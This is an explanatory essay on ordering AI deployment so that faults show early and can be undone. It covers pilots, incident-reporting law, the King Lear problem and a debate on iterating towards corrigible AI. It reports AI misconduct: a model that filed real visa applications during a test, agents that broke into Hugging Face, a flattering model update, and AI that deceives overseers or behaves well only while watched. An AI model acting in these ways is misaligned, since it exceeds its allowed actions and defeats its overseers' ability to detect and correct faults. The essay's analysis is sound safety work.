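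California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over a fault that was already public. The cars had been driving into construction zones for months, and a recall had not stopped them. The state removed the immediate danger without knowing how to fix the software. It could do this fairly easily because few people depended on driverless freeway rides. If Waymo had been carrying half of the state's commuters, and most of them no longer had cars or driving licences, the decision would have been much harder.

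On 3 November, American voters acted on a different kind of problem, the local effects of data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

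The votes show that people can still use an explicit control against a rich industry, although they did not correct a hidden fault in any AI system. They are a small example of the interruption that *Why do we need social singularity?* finds missing from the gradual scenarios. Voters also acted early, since it is easier for a town to refuse a new data centre than to close one that pays a large share of its taxes. But a company that loses a vote in one town can apply to build in another. A town that wants the money then has to decide whether to refuse it when its neighbour might accept. Clarke expects the same collective action problem to keep bad AI systems in use.

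## Can deployment be ordered so that mistakes show early and can be undone?

If people lose the ability to correct a system as they come to depend on it, they should look for its faults before that happens. A common proposal is to use AI first in jobs where mistakes show quickly and people can undo them, and to give it more authority as evidence accumulates. The city with 500 water pumps, for example, could first let its AI suggest a repair schedule for engineers to compare with their own. It could then let the AI run ten of the 100 stations for a summer, and hand over the rest only after staff had tested the pumps at those ten by hand.

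### Collingridge's dilemma

The proposal is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology researcher David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains one of his examples, the car. In 1908 people could still have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later the harm was obvious, but many other technologies depended on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the political side of entrenchment, in which groups that benefit from a technology resist controls on it.

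Collingridge doubted that better forecasts could solve the problem, and advised people to prefer decisions they could correct. A decision is highly "corrigible" if mistakes do little damage and people can discover and repair them quickly and cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also advised people to keep several technical options open, choose systems that still work tolerably well after a mistaken decision, and avoid large fixed investments if they don't know what a remedy would cost.

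Collingridge also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. By these standards, a company can correct a decision to rent a chatbot by the month more easily than a decision to build a data centre for it.

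Some decisions create the evidence that seems to justify them. Collingridge described energy planners who feared shortages and built power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers then used the extra electricity, so the forecast looked right. Similarly, if a hospital buys enough AI to read all its scans and stops training radiologists, it will soon need all the AI it bought. Heavy use of the system would then be poor evidence that buying it was wise.

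Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money. The city would have to pay for inspections and keep engineers who could run the pumps without the AI. To decide how much to spend, it would need some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes are, which Collingridge said people cannot know early on. Croy replies that people are rarely so ignorant. Someone introducing an electric car in 1990 could predict far more about its effects than someone introducing a petrol car in 1908. He also proposes a more modest rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

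### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers irreversible development, such as building on land that nobody could restore. If people might learn more about the consequences later, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Waiting keeps the choice open, and economists call the value of the information gained by waiting the quasi-option value. The OECD names three conditions for it: the consequences are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and people have an opportunity to learn.

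Going ahead is sometimes better than waiting, since the immediate benefits may be larger than the value of the information gained by waiting. The choice also depends on whether people can get that information without going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, contrast two cases. Biologists can study whether the plants in a forest have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down, so a developer can wait for their results. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for starting on a small scale is stronger.

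A pilot, like an exploratory well, provides information before a larger commitment. Suppose an organisation is considering an AI system that it could not withdraw after full deployment. Full deployment is worth 100 if the system is sound and −400 if it is flawed, and there is a 15% chance of a flaw. The expected value is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25, so deploying it is better than rejecting it.

A pilot delays some of the benefits, which cuts the gain from a sound system to 90. If the pilot exposes a flaw, the organisation stops and loses 20. If the pilot misses the flaw, the organisation deploys the system fully and loses 400.

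| Choice | Result if sound | Result if flawed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment at once | 100 | −400 | 25 |
| Pilot that always exposes the flaw | 90 | −20 | 73.5 |
| Pilot that exposes it half the time | 90 | −20 or −400 | 45 |
| Pilot that never exposes it | 90 | −400 | 16.5 |

The best pilot almost triples the expected value, while the worst leaves the organisation worse off than running no pilot. With these numbers, a pilot is worth running only if it has at least about a 15% chance of exposing a flaw that exists.

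A useless pilot can also make people overconfident, because the organisation sees the same pass however good the pilot is at exposing flaws. If a system has a 15% chance of being flawed before the pilot, a pass lowers that chance to zero when the pilot always exposes flaws and to about 8% when it exposes half of them. When the pilot exposes none, the chance is still 15%.

The city's pilot could be any of these, depending on how staff run it. Suppose that only 90% of the pumps at the ten stations work. In mild weather, when each station needs two of its five pumps, the chance that at least one station falls short is below 1%. In a heatwave, when each needs four, the chance is about 57%, so a pilot during a heatwave would expose the flaw roughly half the time. Staff could find the flaw in any weather by testing all 50 pumps by hand.

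Waiting could be better still if research could reveal the flaw without a pilot. Suppose a year of laboratory work would certainly reveal any flaw, and the delay again cut the gain to 90. Waiting would be worth 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, because the organisation would never deploy a flawed system. Waiting for a year without learning anything would be worth only 16.5. The difference of 60 is the quasi-option value. An organisation that overlooked it would compare 16.5 for waiting with 25 for deploying at once, and would deploy.

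### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes the most favourable conditions for learning during deployment. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The AI must therefore be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources quickly. When circumstances change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but developers can train it on the new cases before anything irreversible happens.

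Christiano formalizes this goal by saying that the system's total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, should grow no faster than *ρk*√*T*. Here *ρ* is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, and *T* is the total number of decisions.

Suppose *ρ* and *k* are both 1 and the loss equals this limit. After 100 decisions the total loss is 10, or 0.1 per decision. After 10,000 decisions it is 100, or 0.01 per decision. But if each mistake can cause ten times the loss, or retraining takes ten times as long, the limit is ten times higher. Collingridge's advice to keep the loss from mistakes low and make them quick to correct roughly amounts to keeping *ρ* and *k* small.

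Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for simple learning problems, but not for the neural networks behind modern AI. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and knew of no experiments that contradicted it. A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes people can score each decision correctly. He acknowledges that they sometimes can't, because it may take years to find out which choice was best. Where feedback is slow, *k* may be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

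Low stakes also don't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the steps' combined effect. The Māori had a similar problem when they sold land, since no single sale lost them the country.

Dividing a large task into small decisions does not always make it safe. If 1,000 decisions each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about ten will be wrong, and the people in charge can plan for that. But if 1,000 copies of one model make the decisions, they may all go wrong on the same day for the same reason.

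One reader of Christiano's post later concluded that existing training methods had more or less solved the low-stakes problem, so most of the remaining danger came from sudden, irreversible acts. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users somewhat supports this. But people recognised that fault easily, which they could not do with faults in Christiano's world of tiny pieces.

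### How developers release models

AI developers already deploy in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it publicly in March 2023. Developers now commonly let their own staff use a new model first, then selected testers or a small share of customers, and then everyone else.

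These stages help only if somebody measures the right thing. OpenAI's trial of the update that made its model flatter users measured whether users liked the model, so as a test for flattery, it resembled the pilot in the table's last row.

Using a model internally limits the number of people it can affect, but doesn't always keep the stakes low. Staff may use it to write the company's software and help build its next model, so a hidden fault could spread to later systems before any customer could notice it. Drafting emails would be a safer first job for a new model than alignment research, because mistakes would show sooner and be easier to undo, but developers have strong reasons to give it the research anyway.

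Even a test can have real consequences if the barriers around it fail. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, so the mistake did little harm, but it shows that developers can't always undo what a model does in testing.

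### Incident-reporting rules in late 2026

Laws can help by requiring developers to share what they learn at each stage. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Under the law, a developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model (one of the most capable models). The report must cover the model's abilities, its intended uses and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of such models every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

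The California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial intelligence models* gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger. It also lets members of the public report incidents. But the law defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

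This definition leaves out many of the most useful warnings. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California had stopped Waymo's freeway driving because of near misses, before anyone was hurt. Regulators lose the chance to act that early if a rule applies only after an injury. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener considered the omission a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

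The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation, so regulators may learn of an incident but not its cause.

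According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published practices for handling incidents during training and testing, but these are voluntary.

California may go further. In November a state report recommended independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. It also recommended giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These proposals are not yet law. A shutdown order would be useful only while people could manage without the system, so the state would also need to know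 which hospitals, banks and utilities depended on it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats Senate Bill 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma but applies to laws as well as technologies. Starting with disclosure is sensible as long as governments collect the evidence and act on it faster than developers expand what their systems do.

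### When competition punishes waiting

A company that runs a long pilot may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the pilot example, that loss would have to be large to make immediate deployment the better choice. If the pilot always exposes the flaw, the delay would have to cut the gain from a sound system from 100 to below about 33. If the pilot exposes the flaw only half the time, the cutoff is about 66.

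But those figures count everyone's losses, and a company may care mainly about its own. Suppose the company would bear only 50 of the 400 lost if the system is flawed, and other people would bear 350. Immediate deployment is then worth 77.5 to the company, and the perfect pilot is worth 73.5. The company gains 4 by skipping the pilot, so its managers have a reason to skip it even if they understand that this lowers the total for everyone by 48.5.

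A careful company may give up profits without preventing harm, because a rival can deploy a system with the same flaw. This is a much better argument for requiring all competitors to run the pilot than for dismissing pilots as useless. Genus and Stirling explain that competition can also reduce the number of options. Once everyone expects one technology to win, companies compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives, which leaves fewer to fall back on if it turns out to be flawed.

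Delay can harm people as well as companies. Croy argues that a less flexible approach may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. If an AI could find a treatment for a disease that kills 1,000 people a month, a pilot that delayed the treatment by six months would lead to 6,000 deaths. The case for waiting then depends on how many people a hidden flaw might kill, and on whether doctors could start with patients who have no other treatment, since they would have the most to gain and would risk the least.

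### The King Lear problem

Success at low stakes may not carry over to high stakes. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, describes the King Lear problem, which is that an AI's behaviour while people control it may not show how it would behave if it had a chance to take control. The name comes from Shakespeare's king, who gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him. They reveal their contempt once he has no power over them.

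Karnofsky wishes AI safety were more like car safety. Engineers crash cars on purpose to learn what would happen in a real accident, and drivers try new models on quiet roads, where faulty steering will probably fail too. The worst result of a missed fault is usually a few accidents and a recall. But an AI deceiving its developers could do every small job well.

Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently in tests, but researchers could measure their exhaust on ordinary roads. Nobody should test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to seize power. A pilot could therefore have almost no chance of detecting this kind of flaw, in which case its expected value in the example would be about 16.5.

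Karnofsky suggests two lines of research that might help. Developers could simulate opportunities to take control and penalise the AI for using them, though an AI that recognised the simulation might learn to behave well only in simulations. Or, if they could make AI systems reliably honest, they could ask a system whether it would disempower people if it had the chance, and so learn the answer without deploying the system.

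The objection is strongest when the system is a strategic optimiser, which can anticipate the checks it will face. It is much weaker for ordinary faults, such as the pump schedule's rule for counting unavailable pumps, because that rule works the same way at ten stations as at 100. Staged deployment should catch many ordinary faults, even if it cannot rule out the more dangerous strategic ones.

The system may also change between stages. Karnofsky compares experiments on today's AI with medical research on mice, which can be informative but may not show what will happen in people. If the city tests one model for a summer and its supplier installs a much more capable one in the autumn, the old results are weak evidence of how the new model would use its greater abilities. The city would need at least a short new pilot after every major upgrade.

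### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms are too rare to show up reliably in a pilot. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Among 500 million users, the same rate would produce about 5,000 cases.

Other harms arise only on a large scale. An AI that sells when prices fall has little effect on the market if one investment fund uses it, but if thousands do, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. Ten AI agents can form 45 pairs, while 10,000 can form about 50 million, so a large network has far more ways for agents to copy each other's faults or work together against their instructions. The wider effects on jobs, skills and political power may also become visible only after many organisations have made the same choice.

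Treating each expansion as another pilot is too slow when harms take years to appear. Going from 10,000 users to 500 million takes about 16 doublings. If a developer watches for a month after each doubling, the process takes 16 months. If the harm takes two years to appear and the developer waits that long each time, the process takes more than 30 years, and no competitive company would wait that long voluntarily.

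Evidence from one place may also be of limited use in another. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so AI developers will have to learn by trial and error in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. A hospital therefore can't rely entirely on another hospital's successful pilot.

Harms that no pilot can reveal require safeguards that still work at full scale. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too sharply and so limit the damage even if nobody has diagnosed the fault. Stock exchanges can close for a few minutes without much harm, but an AI that controls a power grid needs a fallback that can keep electricity flowing, and operators who regularly practice using it.

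### Can people iterate towards a correctable AI?

In AI alignment, a "corrigible" system is usually one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's sole goal, asks in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) whether people could start with a roughly corrigible AI and carefully improve it until it was fully corrigible. Staged deployment would be much safer with a corrigible AI, because people could undo a bad step even if they hadn't caught the fault beforehand.

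Harms imagines Yunna, an AI about as capable as a very clever person that can run as thousands of cooperating copies. Its developers control how many copies run and how fast, read its thoughts in ordinary language, and set traps to see how it behaves when it seems to be unwatched. They trained it to report its own faults and to accept being shut down. But the training examples contain mistakes, so Yunna has a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility.

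The essay groups the dangers into three. Harms estimates a 25% chance of disaster from Yunna suddenly becoming much more capable, 50% from Yunna deceiving people or hiding problems, and 70% from the developers being confused about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms presents this as thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on independence. If every team careful enough to avoid the third danger also avoided the other two, the chance of success would be 30%.

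Harms doesn't recommend the plan, and thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would be reckless and would probably fail. Wentworth, whose 2022 essay prompted Harms's reply, thinks people can already know that it would fail, and Harms disagrees.

Wentworth objects that training can reward Yunna for reports that sound like an honest search for hidden schemes, but not for the search itself, and a convincing fake may be easier to produce. Harms compares this to teaching algebra. A student who gives the right answers may be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but the teacher can set harder problems, take away the student's devices and ask for explanations. Each test leaves some doubt, but after enough of them it is reasonable to believe the student knows algebra.

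Wentworth replies that people who use something easy to observe as evidence for something hard to observe usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and may even change their minds in the wrong direction. This seems too strong as a general rule, since doctors and engineers often use indirect measurements successfully. But they could usually check those measurements against known outcomes, as the heart drug trial did by counting deaths. Yunna's developers could check many of its answers this way, but not its willingness to give up power it had never held.

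Harms also asks why other fields make progress despite similar problems. Wentworth answers that some fields avoid them, for example through market feedback, which can work if enough customers can recognise a bad product. Fields without such a check mostly make no progress or only pretend to make it.
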